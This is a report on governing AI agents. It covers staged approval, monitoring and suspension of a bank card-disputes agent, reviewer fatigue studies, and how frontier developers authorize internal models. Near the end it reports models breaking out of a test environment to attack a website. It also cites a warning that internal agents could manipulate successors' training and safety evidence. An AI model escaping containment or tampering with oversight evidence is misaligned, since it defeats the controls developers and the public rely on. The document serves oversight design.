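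Fair treatment raises both kinds of legal question. A bank may not refuse credit card disputes because of a customer's race or religion, and the lawyers would block an agent that used either as a factor. Whether unequal results without that intent are illegal is more contested, and federal bank regulators have moved away from treating them as violations. Suppose the agent refuses 6% of claims overall but 12% of those in imperfect English. Those claims might be weaker, or the agent might be misreading them. Compliance can have employees re-examine a sample, and management then decides what to do about the difference, which may or may not be unlawful. Even if it is lawful, the bank should correct any wrong refusals.

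The records rule limits what the privacy officer can ask for. A proposal to delete every case record after 30 days, or to strip out customers' names after a year, could destroy evidence the bank must keep for two years. Privacy staff can still ask to have everything else deleted sooner, such as spare copies of a customer's transactions in the agent's logs.

A privacy assessment covers what data the agent reads, why it needs the data, who receives it and how long the bank keeps it. According to Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC framework, a bank may also consider new data the system creates, including prompts, outputs and logs, and may revisit privacy questions when the model, provider, data or purpose changes. EU data protection law requires an assessment before high-risk processing and restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects on people. A European bank may therefore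 have to let customers have an employee review a refusal.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness. EU lawmakers postponed these duties in 2026, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Most of the Act's other rules took effect on 2 August 2026.

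From December 2027, a company that uses a listed high-risk system will have to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the company controls the input data, it must make sure the data suit the system's purpose. It must suspend use if the system presents a serious risk, and report serious incidents. It must also tell people when the system helps make decisions about them and, in many cases, explain the system's role if they ask. A bank that uses AI to assess creditworthiness must first assess the effect on people's fundamental rights.

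The company must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't require a person to approve every decision, so human-on-the-loop oversight can be enough. But an employee who isn't allowed to stop the system, or doesn't understand its output well enough to know when to stop it, would not meet the requirement.

The disputes agent is probably not high-risk, because the Act's list covers creditworthiness but not card disputes. That could change if the bank used the agent's findings to assess loan applicants. A company that repurposes a system this way can take on the provider's duties, which are much heavier than a user's, so the exclusions in the request file also help with legal review.

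Reviewers of a hiring agent should plan now for the Act's rules for high-risk systems, because a one-year authorization granted in December 2026 would come up for renewal just as those rules begin. The Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market by then until their design changes significantly, but agents change so often that few companies should count on the exemption lasting.

### Who can be personally liable

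#### Directors and officers in Delaware

Many large US companies, including the parent companies of banks, are incorporated in Delaware. Its courts set out directors' duty of oversight in a 1996 case about Caremark, a health care company. Directors breach the duty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system that alerts them to legal and other serious risks, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings. Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf, but they have to show bad faith, so most of these cases fail.

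One case that survived involved Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products killed three people. In 2019, Delaware's Supreme Court let the case go ahead because the board had no regular process for overseeing food safety, the most important risk in its business. By analogy, a bank's board would be in a weak position if it had never asked for a report on agents that were deciding thousands of customers' legal claims.

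The duty applies much less to ordinary business losses than to legal violations. In 2009, a Delaware court dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors should have spotted the danger in subprime mortgages. Directors are therefore unlikely to be liable if a faulty agent overpays customers by $80,000. They are more likely to be liable if they read several reports that the agent was refusing legally required refunds and did nothing. Directors who knowingly let a company break the law breach their duty even when the company profits.

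In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware court held that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight. Shareholders had accused the company's head of human resources of ignoring signs of sexual harassment. The court said that officers are generally responsible for their own areas and must report serious warnings upward. Five weeks later, it dismissed the claims against the directors.

Courts have not yet tested how these duties apply to AI agents. If a monitoring system produces 2,000 alerts a month, it is unclear how many an officer could leave unread before a court inferred bad faith, or whether an officer "knows" about a warning that only another AI agent has read. A bank can avoid having to argue about what an officer knew by sending serious alerts to a named person, who must record a response.

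#### Senior managers in Britain

Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, relies on regulators instead of shareholders. Regulators approve the people in a bank's most senior roles, and each of these managers has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalize the manager if they show that the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. They don't have to prove bad faith, so a careless manager runs a greater risk in Britain than in Delaware.

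In 2018, the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many lost access to their accounts. In 2023, a regulator fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure the bank supervised the supplier running the system. The case didn't involve AI, but an executive who accepts a supplier's word that its AI agent is ready could face a similar complaint.

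What counts as reasonable steps for an agent is also untested. A monthly error report may be enough for a slow process, but probably not for a disputes agent that could make 500 wrong decisions between reports.

#### Choosing the accountable executive

Both systems favor naming an executive who already runs the business the agent works in. For the disputes agent, that is the head of retail banking, who has the authority to stop it and staff who can tell when its refusals are wrong. The head of card disputes manages it day to day, but may be too junior to hold one of Britain's senior manager roles. If a bank names its chief AI officer for every agent, she becomes responsible for decisions about disputes, lending and hiring that she has little chance of keeping track of, though she could still be responsible for the shared platform.

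When three departments share an agent, the bank should name one lead executive and record which parts of the agent the other two departments control. Otherwise, each department can plausibly say that another was monitoring it.

### Agents from outside suppliers

#### The guidance on third parties

A bank that buys an agent keeps its legal duties to customers. In 2023, US regulators issued guidance on outside suppliers that covers planning, due diligence, the contract, monitoring and termination. Under the guidance, banks should keep an inventory of all third-party relationships and supervise more rigorously those that support critical activities.

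Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) describes a replacement for that guidance, which regulators proposed in September. The proposal omits the detailed list of factors to consider in contract negotiations and drops the category of critical activities. Banks would concentrate instead on "higher-risk" relationships, where a disruption could lead to a non-trivial violation of law or materially harm the bank's finances. The regulators will accept comments until 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The 2023 guidance stays in place until they finish the new one, and both versions are non-binding.

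The disputes agent would probably count as higher-risk, because the bank could miss legal deadlines on thousands of claims if the supplier's service stopped. But the definition is based on disruption, and an agent can also do harm while the service is running. For example, a supplier's update could make the agent refuse valid claims. A bank should therefore ask about bad decisions as well as outages.

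Bank examiners already ask whether suppliers and their subcontractors meet the bank's own standards, whether an AI system can reach or infer data beyond its limits, and whether the bank can shut the system down, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). The article cites a Reuters report based on unnamed sources.

#### The contract

The contract has to give the bank what its other reviewers need.

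| Term | What the bank could ask for | Why the disputes agent needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model changes | 60 days' notice, with the old version available until the bank switches | MRM has to retest the agent |
| Logs | A full record of each case, which the bank can export and keep | Customers may ask for the evidence behind a refusal |
| Audit | Independent test reports, and the names of subcontractors | The supplier may be using another company's language model |
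| Data | No training on customers' data without permission | Card transactions can reveal illnesses and debts |
| Exit | Six months of continued service, and the return of all data | Employees or another agent must take over 10,000 cases a month |
| Liability | Compensation that covers repayments to customers | The bank owes its customers whatever the supplier pays |

Thirty days' notice of a model change is too short here. Validators need to score 2,300 cases to detect a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2%. At 15 minutes per case, that takes 575 hours, or nearly five weeks for three people.

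Liability clauses often provide less compensation than they appear to. Suppose the bank pays the supplier $10,000 a month and the contract caps compensation at three months' fees. If a two-day fault costs the bank $80,000, it bears at least $50,000 of the loss. Suppliers may also face claims from people harmed by their tools. PYMNTS reports that a court let discrimination claims proceed against the software company Workday on the theory that its screening tool had acted as the employer's agent. That might give an injured person a second party to sue, but it doesn't release the company that used the tool from liability.

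A small bank will seldom get all these terms from a large AI supplier, but it can compensate for missing ones with its own controls. For example, if the supplier won't give notice of changes, the bank can test the agent every night and have employees approve refunds after an unexplained shift in the results. If the supplier won't provide logs, the lawyers should block the purchase unless the bank can record the evidence itself, because the bank can't meet its duties to customers without it.

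#### Judging the agent by its autonomy

mhsu2112's essay on the PocketOS accident proposes a different way to review suppliers' products. The usual approach assumes that a supplier provides a defined and stable service, but an agent's behavior changes with its model and tools. It also works inside the bank that uses it, can reach other suppliers' systems, and may finish a harmful action before anyone can respond. An examiner who studies only the supplier could miss how much authority the agent has within the bank.

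The essay therefore sorts products into tiers of autonomy, adapted from the car industry's six levels of driving automation. A product's tier depends on whether it can start and complete actions that affect the bank or its customers, regardless of whether the supplier calls it a chatbot, a copilot or a workflow tool. Ordinary supplier review would continue for matters such as contracts and due diligence.

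Autonomy is a better starting point than the supplier's label, but it doesn't measure how much harm an agent could do. An agent that sorts incoming mail by itself could be in the same tier as one that pays refunds by itself, so the bank should combine autonomy with possible harm, as it does for agents it builds. The comparison with cars is also imperfect, because a car's level of automation is part of its design, while an administrator can change an agent's autonomy with one setting.

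#### A feature that nobody reviewed

Suppose the bank bought software in 2022 to organize dispute files. Clerks use it to read claims, and they click a button to pay refunds. Vendor risk staff rated it as a filing tool. In a routine update, the supplier adds a feature that settles simple claims automatically, and a team leader switches it on to clear a backlog.

No reviewer learns that the software now pays refunds without an employee's decision. The purchasing department has no new contract to examine, and the inventory already lists the supplier as approved. Security doesn't issue a new login because the software already had the access it needed to pay refunds. The model risk management (MRM) team never receives a request file.

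The proposed third-party guidance could widen this gap. According to Morrison Foerster, banks may decide not to keep extensive inventories of limited-risk suppliers, such as those that handle clerical work. That saves effort, but clerical software is the kind of product to which a supplier might add an agent, and a bank that has dropped the supplier from its inventory will have nobody tracking the updates.

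The contract can require the supplier to deliver new agent features switched off and to announce them separately from other changes. The bank can also allow only a few administrators to switch them on, and they must check for an authorization first. Because people will sometimes miss an announcement or ignore a rule, the refund system should reject any payment that doesn't carry the name of either the employee who approved it or an agent in the inventory.

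## Conditions of approval, monitoring and withdrawal

Once the reviewers have finished, the risk committee has to decide how much the disputes agent may do on its first day. Tests can't reveal every fault that will appear in live work, so starting the agent with little power and adding more as results come in is safer than allowing refunds of up to $500 immediately.

### Approval in stages

A bank could take the agent through five stages. In this table, a serious error means paying the wrong customer, splitting a refund to get around the cap, or opening a file the agent has no permission to read.

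| Stage | What the agent does | Evidence for moving up | Results that move it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Trial on past cases | Decides closed disputes in a test environment | 3,000 cases with no serious errors and at most 45 ordinary ones | None, since this is the lowest stage |
| 2. Suggestions only | Suggests decisions on live cases, which employees decide | One month in which experts find the agent wrong no more often than the employees | Any serious error |
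| 3. Action with human approval | Prepares each refund or refusal, which waits for an employee | Two months with no duplicate payments, a successful stop drill, and reviewers who catch 80% of planted errors | Any serious error, or reviewers who catch under 60% of planted errors |
| 4. Action under watch | Settles claims up to $200 alone | Six months with no serious errors and at most 1.5% ordinary errors in a daily sample | Any serious error, or four errors in one week's sample |
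| 5. Wider limits | Settles claims up to $500 alone | None, but the approval still expires | The same as in stage 4 |

An agent with a true error rate of 1% would almost always pass the first test, while one with a rate of 2% would fail about 97% of the time. In the second stage, employees should decide each case before they see the agent's suggestion. Otherwise their agreement may only mean that they followed it.

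The thresholds in the table are examples. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) defines similar stages but leaves the thresholds to each organization because they depend on the work. It recommends collecting evidence on how often people agree with the agent or override it, how often the agent declines to decide, and whether its performance is stable across teams and shifts. An agent with a good yearly average could still perform poorly every January, when the Christmas disputes arrive.

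An agent should move back more easily than it moves up. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) describes a framework in which moving up requires evidence and a recorded human authorization, but the system moves an agent back automatically when quality falls. The framework grants autonomy separately for each skill, so the disputes agent could be at stage 4 for duplicate charges and at stage 3 for goods that never arrived.

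*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI, lets any team member move an agent back to a lower level of autonomy without formal approval. The triggers are a critical error, an error rate that stays too high for two review cycles, and too few staff to check the agent's work. Moving an agent back because of a staff shortage can backfire, because an agent that needs approval for every case creates more checking, so a bank that is short of reviewers should give the agent fewer cases instead.

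Automatic rules will sometimes move a good agent back. At an error rate of 1%, the four-error alarm goes off two or three times a year. Approving every case for a week takes up to 117 hours and costs about $4,700. If the error rate had really risen to 5%, the agent would have made about 93 extra wrong decisions that week, so the false alarms are worth their cost.

The bank makes most of the savings at stage 3, although the head of card disputes may object that the stages delay them. Checking a prepared decision takes three minutes, compared with 15 to settle a dispute from scratch, so the bank saves 2,000 of the 2,500 hours a month it could save with no checking.

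Some advisers would never let the agent leave that stage. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), written for small and medium-sized companies, lists autonomous payment among the uses to avoid. *CAGE-1* (2026), a framework for evaluating companies' agents, recommends that most companies begin with agents that only summarize information or prepare actions for approval. That is good advice for a company that has nobody to test an agent. The disputes agent is less dangerous than "autonomous payment" suggests, because it can only send refunds to the original card, up to a daily limit. Still, a bank may keep a capable agent at stage 3 indefinitely. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) calls the gap between what an agent can do and what it may do "a deliberate governance choice".

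### The approval record

The committee's decision should fit on one page that a night supervisor can understand without calling anyone. This record covers stage 4.

| Entry | Approval record for the disputes agent |
|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Ask for a receipt, pay or refuse a refund, send an approved letter |
| Limits | Claims up to $200 alone; claims from $200 to $500 with an employee's approval; $40,000 a day in total |
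| Version | The language model, instructions and tools that MRM tested |
| Owner | Head of card disputes, by name |
| Approved by | Risk committee, 1 December 2026 |
| Risk accepted by | Head of retail banking, by name |
| Conditions | Employees decide cases with foreign-currency receipts; refusal letters explain how to reach an employee; staff re-examine 20 random cases a day |
| Expiry date | 31 May 2027; without renewal, the agent returns to stage 3 |
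| Who may suspend it alone | The disputes supervisor on duty, the security officer on call, the head of MRM or the head of compliance |
| Who may restart it | The chair of the risk committee, on MRM's advice; the head of MRM alone after a false alarm |
| Changes that need a new approval | A new model version or tool, wider data access, higher limits, new customers, or a new use of its decisions |

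The first approval lasts only six months because the bank has little evidence from live cases. A year may be reasonable for later approvals. If the agent stopped when its approval expired, the department would face hundreds of unsettled claims the next morning, and the committee would feel pressure to renew the approval without reviewing it. Returning the agent to stage 3 allows work to continue while the owner makes her case for renewal.

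The bank also has to keep its systems consistent with the record. Every night, software can compare the limits in the refund system with those in the record and alert the owner to any difference.

### What human approval costs

Reviewing all 10,000 cases at three minutes each takes 500 hours a month. After meetings, training and leave, an employee has perhaps 120 productive hours, so the work needs about four full-time reviewers. At $40 an hour, the reviews cost $20,000 a month.

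If 8% of the cases exceed $200 and employees review only those, they have 800 cases to check. That takes 40 hours, a third of one person's month, and costs $1,600. If those cases average $300, they total $240,000, or 30% of the $800,000 that the agent could refund.

A dollar threshold protects customers much less. If errors are spread evenly, 92 of the agent's 100 monthly errors are in cases that nobody reviews in advance. Dishonest customers may also learn to claim $199. The daily sample of 20 cases helps with both problems because it covers claims of every size, though it finds errors only after they have reached customers. At 15 minutes a case, the sample takes about 150 hours a month. Reviewing the larger claims as well brings the total to 190 hours, well under half the time needed to review everything.

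The bank could also review the cases the agent is least sure about. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, the first needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the second 29.6%. The second was probably better at signaling which answers were doubtful. On 10,000 cases, the difference would be 960 reviews, or 48 hours a month. A bank choosing between suppliers should therefore compare how much review each agent needs as well as its accuracy.

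### When reviewers stop catching errors

These calculations assume that reviewers pay attention throughout the day, but several recent studies suggest that many don't. The studies involved people who review software, so their numbers may not apply to card disputes.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment. The company hired 1,053 professional testers to work with its coding agent, which asked for permission before running commands. Partway through each session, one request was for a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more others. At three minutes a case, someone reviewing disputes would reach 50 cases in two and a half hours.

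Anthropic published the experiment to support replacing these requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than a bank employee. But ordinary users approve 97% of such requests too. When the agent presents a whole plan, they reject it 39% of the time. A bank could therefore show reviewers the complete case, including the claim, the evidence and the proposed letter, and ask for one decision instead of several small approvals.

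Reviewers have particular trouble catching errors in work that looks good. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six tasks each to do with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a fault but passed the automatic checks. The programmers fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers whether they are sure would reveal few of these misses.

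A visible failure made the programmers more alert, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These groups are small, and the tasks varied in difficulty. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and beginners fixed 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The bank should choose reviewers who know card disputes well, even if they have never used an agent.

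Scrutiny may also decline over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews of AI-written code by 400 people on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The reviewers approved 30.1% of submissions in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second. They wrote 22% fewer comments in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. The agents may have improved, which would justify more approvals, but Yu and colleagues had no measure of the code's quality. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), found the same change in approvals but no decline in the language of the comments. Approvals rose steadily, so a bank can't wait for an obvious moment when its reviewers stop checking.

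More review can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a set number of cases, after which reliability falls by two percentage points per case to a minimum of 20%. If that number is 50, sending every action for review lets through 39% of the dangerous ones, while sending 72% of actions lets through 22%. This result follows from the fatigue Turan assumed, and nobody has yet measured how a real reviewer's reliability changes with the number of cases.

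Under the same formula, four reviewers sharing the disputes agent's 476 cases per working day would check 119 each and catch about two-thirds of the errors. One reviewer checking only the day's 38 claims above $200 would stay within the limit of 50. To review every case within that limit, the bank could have ten employees each spend two and a half hours a day on reviews and the rest of the day on other work. This takes the same total hours as four people reviewing all day.

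Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and re-examining long runs of approvals. The bank can also keep planting errors after launch and show reviewers which ones they missed. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed 28% of hidden faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first-round results. Practice may explain some of the improvement.

### Changes that need a new approval

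A change to an agent is material if it could alter what the agent decides, whom it affects, what it can access or how much it can lose. The bank should list the most common cases in advance so that owners don't have to argue about each one.

| Change | What could go wrong | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The agent refuses more valid claims | MRM retests it, and it spends two weeks at stage 3 |
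| New tool | It takes an action nobody reviewed | Security reviews the tool, and the committee approves it |
| Wider data access | It exposes private records | Privacy and security review the access |
| Higher limits | A fault costs more | The head of retail banking accepts the larger loss, and the committee approves it |
| New customers, such as businesses | Different rules apply, and the cases are unfamiliar | Legal reviews the change, and these cases start at stage 1 |
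| New use of its decisions | Another agent treats refusals as debts | Reviewers assign one tier to both agents together |

Correcting a spelling mistake in a letter needs no new approval. Lowering the daily limit in an emergency needs none either, and the bank should let staff do it immediately. But a change that looks cautious can still harm customers. If the owner tells the agent to demand stronger evidence, the bank pays out less, but more customers may lose refunds they deserve, so that change is material.

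The bank can also let test results trigger a review. *Soei* (2026) proposes levels of autonomy for coding agents. Under this scheme, an agent automatically drops to a lower level when repeated tests or live results cross a threshold, for example after a model upgrade. This catches a harmful change even when nobody thought it was material.

US regulators favor event triggers over a fixed schedule for validating models. Under SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and other agencies base the timing on factors such as how a model is used and how often it changes. This approach also suits AI agents, because a yearly review is too slow to catch a harmful update.

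Approvals should have a fixed expiry date because an agent's circumstances can change while the agent stays the same. Customers may learn which stories persuade it, a new kind of fraud may appear, or the last employee who understood the old process may leave. None of these events produces a change request. An expiry date also makes the owner justify keeping the agent. If only certain events trigger a review, somebody else has to find a reason to reopen the approval.

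Event triggers can take a lot of staff time. If the supplier releases a new model every two months and each retest takes 575 hours, the bank spends 3,450 hours a year on retests, more than two people's work. It could skip some versions while the supplier still supports the old one. A bank should use both event triggers and scheduled reviews. A review triggered by an event should reset the date of the next scheduled review only if it covered the whole agent, so a check of one new tool shouldn't postpone the full review by a year.

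### Suspending and restarting the agent

Bank examiners have started asking who would step in if an AI system went wrong. *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a Reuters report published by The Standard and based on unnamed sources, describes questions about "kill switches" and "clarity on who has authority to intervene". A list of names and phone numbers is the clearest answer a bank can give, though the sources didn't mention a demand for names. In October, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that US regulators were also asking whether banks can control increasingly autonomous systems.

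Wolters Kluwer asked 230 US banking professionals in which area of AI risk their bank was least prepared, and 34% chose kill-switch protocols, while 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators. American Banker added these figures together for its headline, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (2026), but a bank may still have some protection in the area where it is least prepared.

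#### Who may order a stop

Several people should be able to suspend the disputes agent without asking anyone else. McKee (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argues that an organization controls a system only if someone there can notice serious trouble, object to it, and halt and undo what the system is doing. That person must also stand to lose something by failing to act. The disputes supervisor is likely to notice a problem first but may fear blame for stopping the agent unnecessarily. The bank should therefore state in writing that it won't penalize anyone who stops the agent in good faith.

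The costs support this policy. Settling a day's 333 cases by hand takes 83 hours and costs about $3,300, while a fault could cost $40,000 a day. On those figures alone, stopping the agent for a day is worthwhile if the chance of such a fault is above about one in twelve.

#### How the work continues

Suspension can be partial. Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the FDIC, told American Banker that banks should first slow a system down, then restrict it, then require human approval, and only then stop it. Returning the disputes agent to human approval takes about 17 hours of staff time a day, a fifth of what a full stop requires. Human approval is enough if the agent has started judging receipts badly. If it is paying claims twice or an attacker controls it, the supervisor should order a full stop, which the security team will already have tested.

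If the bank stopped the agent completely, a department with only four reviewers could settle about 90 of the 476 claims that arrive each working day. After ten working days, more than 3,800 claims would be waiting, and the oldest debit card claims would reach their legal deadline. The bank can gain time on those claims by crediting customers provisionally, so the suspension plan should name who orders the credits and who can lend staff to the department.

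Those staff also need to remember how to settle a dispute. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of AI systems weakens the skills people need to oversee them. The bank can give its reviewers practice by having them decide each day's 20 sampled cases before they see the agent's answers.

#### What to report, and who may restart it

The person who stops the agent should record the time, the reason and the last case it handled, and tell the owner, security and MRM immediately. The head of retail banking and the chair of the risk committee should hear the same day. Staff should then look for every affected customer and repay those the agent wrongly refused. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC notes that laws, regulations and contracts may require notifications. The lawyers should list these and their deadlines before launch so that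 nobody has to search for them during an incident.

The head of card disputes shouldn't decide alone to restart the agent, since her department's results suffer while it is off. MRM first has to find the cause and test the fix on the cases that failed. The chair of the risk committee can then authorize a restart, usually one stage lower than before. If nobody can find the cause, the agent should return only to make suggestions. After a false alarm, the head of MRM can restart it the same day, because a long wait would discourage staff from stopping it next time.

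If the same fault leads to a third suspension, or no owner asks to renew the approval, the bank should withdraw it permanently. Security cancels the agent's credentials, and the owner checks whether any other agent depends on its decisions. The bank then lists the agent as retired in its inventory and keeps the case records for at least the two years that the payment rules require.

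## How AI developers authorize their own agents

The companies that build the most capable language models also use them to run their own agents. At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, agents write software and help with research, often running on models that the public cannot yet use. Each company therefore decides both whether its own staff may use a new model and whether customers may.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) set out how the companies handle the most serious risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If an internal coding agent deleted a company database, the harm would be far below that threshold. The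 companies presumably authorize such agents through ordinary engineering and security procedures, which they describe only briefly.

### Who may say yes

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Internal experts, who draft a risk report | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders | Not named |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a person the chief executive designates | An "appropriate governance function" |
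| Who can object | Staff, through feedback on the report or a complaint | The advisory group, in its recommendation, and any employee through a complaint | Legal, compliance and safety reviewers, through escalation procedures |
| What the board sees | The decision, the report and the internal feedback, after approval | The process, and any report it asks for | Not stated |
| Internal use | The risk report covers the riskiest internal models | The same process covers agents that greatly extend what AI can do | High-risk internal use needs approval, except for misuse risks |

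At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy, decide whether to go ahead. It isn't clear who would prevail if they disagreed. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects most of the directors, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They have to approve the risk report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little to the dangers rival developers already create. That argument warrants extra scrutiny because every developer could make it by pointing to the others.

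OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews a report on what a model can do and, if the model is dangerous enough, another on its safeguards. The company's leadership (the chief executive or a designated person) appoints the group's members and chair, makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, so the group cannot block a decision by stalling. The board can reverse a decision, and OpenAI (2025) wrote that the board's safety committee could delay a release until the company resolved the committee's concerns. For a public release, the power to delay is more useful than the power to reverse, because millions of people may have used a dangerous model before the board reverses the decision.

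Google DeepMind reveals the least, describing its governance structure in a single paragraph that names no committee or executive. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis published on Substack, calls the section "thin" and criticizes the framework's reliance on internal judgment with limited outside accountability. The company may well have a capable review body, but outsiders can't tell whether its members answer to the people who want to launch the model.

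### Using a model before its release

An AI developer's internal agents can reach things that a customer's agent can't. Anthropic warns that agents widely used at AI companies could have the opportunity to manipulate their successors' training and the evidence the company uses to judge whether those successors are safe. Internal agents also work on a large scale. If 1,000 engineers use a new coding agent for 60 working days before its release, and each accepts ten of its changes a day, the company's systems will contain 600,000 of the agent's changes by release day.

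None of the three companies treats internal use exactly like a public release. OpenAI comes closest, because the advisory group that reviews its public releases also reviews significant agents that only its staff will use, if they substantially advance what AI can do. But OpenAI requires different safeguards for internal and external use. A model it rates "High" for biological risk needs protection against misuse only before external deployment. A model rated High for cyberattacks also needs safeguards against its own misbehavior before staff use it on a large scale. At the top rating, "Critical", safeguards must be in place even during development.

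Google DeepMind requires no such approval for internal use when the danger is misuse, because it considers background checks and access restrictions adequate for its own staff. It does require approval when a model could speed up AI research or escape human control. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it was extending safety case reviews, in which developers use evidence to argue that they have made a risk manageable, to "large-scale" internal deployments of models with advanced research abilities. The 2026 framework refers instead to "high-risk" internal deployments, so someone must first judge whether a deployment is high-risk.

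At Anthropic, outsiders may learn about an internal model only after staff have started using it. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, which must cover any model that does large-scale research with full autonomy. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analyzed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. It must also discuss whether its decisions to launch models internally between reports still appear reasonable, which is a useful check on its judgment but can't prevent an initial mistake.

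External testing can also come late. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one developer said that before broad internal deployment, external testers had finished testing for scheming, cyberattack skills and awareness of being tested. Another said external tests finished only after broad internal deployment.

In the United States, a company needs permission to fly an experimental aircraft or give an untested drug to volunteers, even if it never sells either. An AI developer could similarly assess a model before staff use it widely, limit which teams can use it and which systems it can access, and report its findings to a government agency. It could also introduce an agent in stages, as a bank does with its disputes agent. A new coding agent could start by suggesting changes to one team, and get access to the code that trains and tests other models only after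 a separate approval.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It let each kind of work resume once it passed a security check. On 7 August, the company concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have Critical cyber capabilities.

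OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behavior. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while researchers ran smaller ones to gather evidence about the model's behavior.

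OpenAI gave two main reasons: it wanted to strengthen the barriers around its research systems, and it needed to monitor more of what happened inside them. Until then, it had mainly monitored internal deployments and the training runs it considered riskiest, and had missed some other work in which models used tools. Under the new rules, a serious alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

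The pause shows that a developer will sometimes accept a costly delay, though this one followed an accident. The announcement is an incomplete record of an authorization. It explains what stopped and why, but not who ordered the pause, whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended it, or what result would let the largest run begin. A bank's approval record for the disputes agent would include all three.

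OpenAI has since tightened its approach. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. Later that month, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would move the decision well ahead of both internal use and release. OpenAI had released Astra models to the public by November, when its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

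### How this compares with a bank

At the bank, the risk committee approves the disputes agent and the head of retail banking accepts the remaining risk. At OpenAI, the chief executive can do both and also chooses the advisers. Nobody at OpenAI below the chief executive has a stated power to block a launch. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer may have that power, since the company's policy requires a joint decision. OpenAI's on-call teams can halt an activity that triggers a serious alert, much as the bank's disputes supervisor can suspend the agent, but they can do so only once the model is running.

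Independence from the product side is hard to judge from outside. OpenAI's group includes leaders from across the company, and its framework doesn't exclude people who run products. Anthropic doesn't require its Responsible Scaling Officer to be independent of research or product work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that at the end of July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI denies disbanding it, and told Constantin that the leaders for cyber, biological and self-improvement risks all report to the head of safety. That keeps them out of the product teams' chain of command, at least up to the head of safety, but it doesn't show whether the head of safety can stop a launch that the chief executive wants.

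None of the three frameworks gives internal audit a role in checking approvals. Anthropic's nearest substitute is a roughly annual external review of whether the company followed its main procedures. The review excludes "substantive outcomes", so it might reveal a missing approval but not a poor decision.

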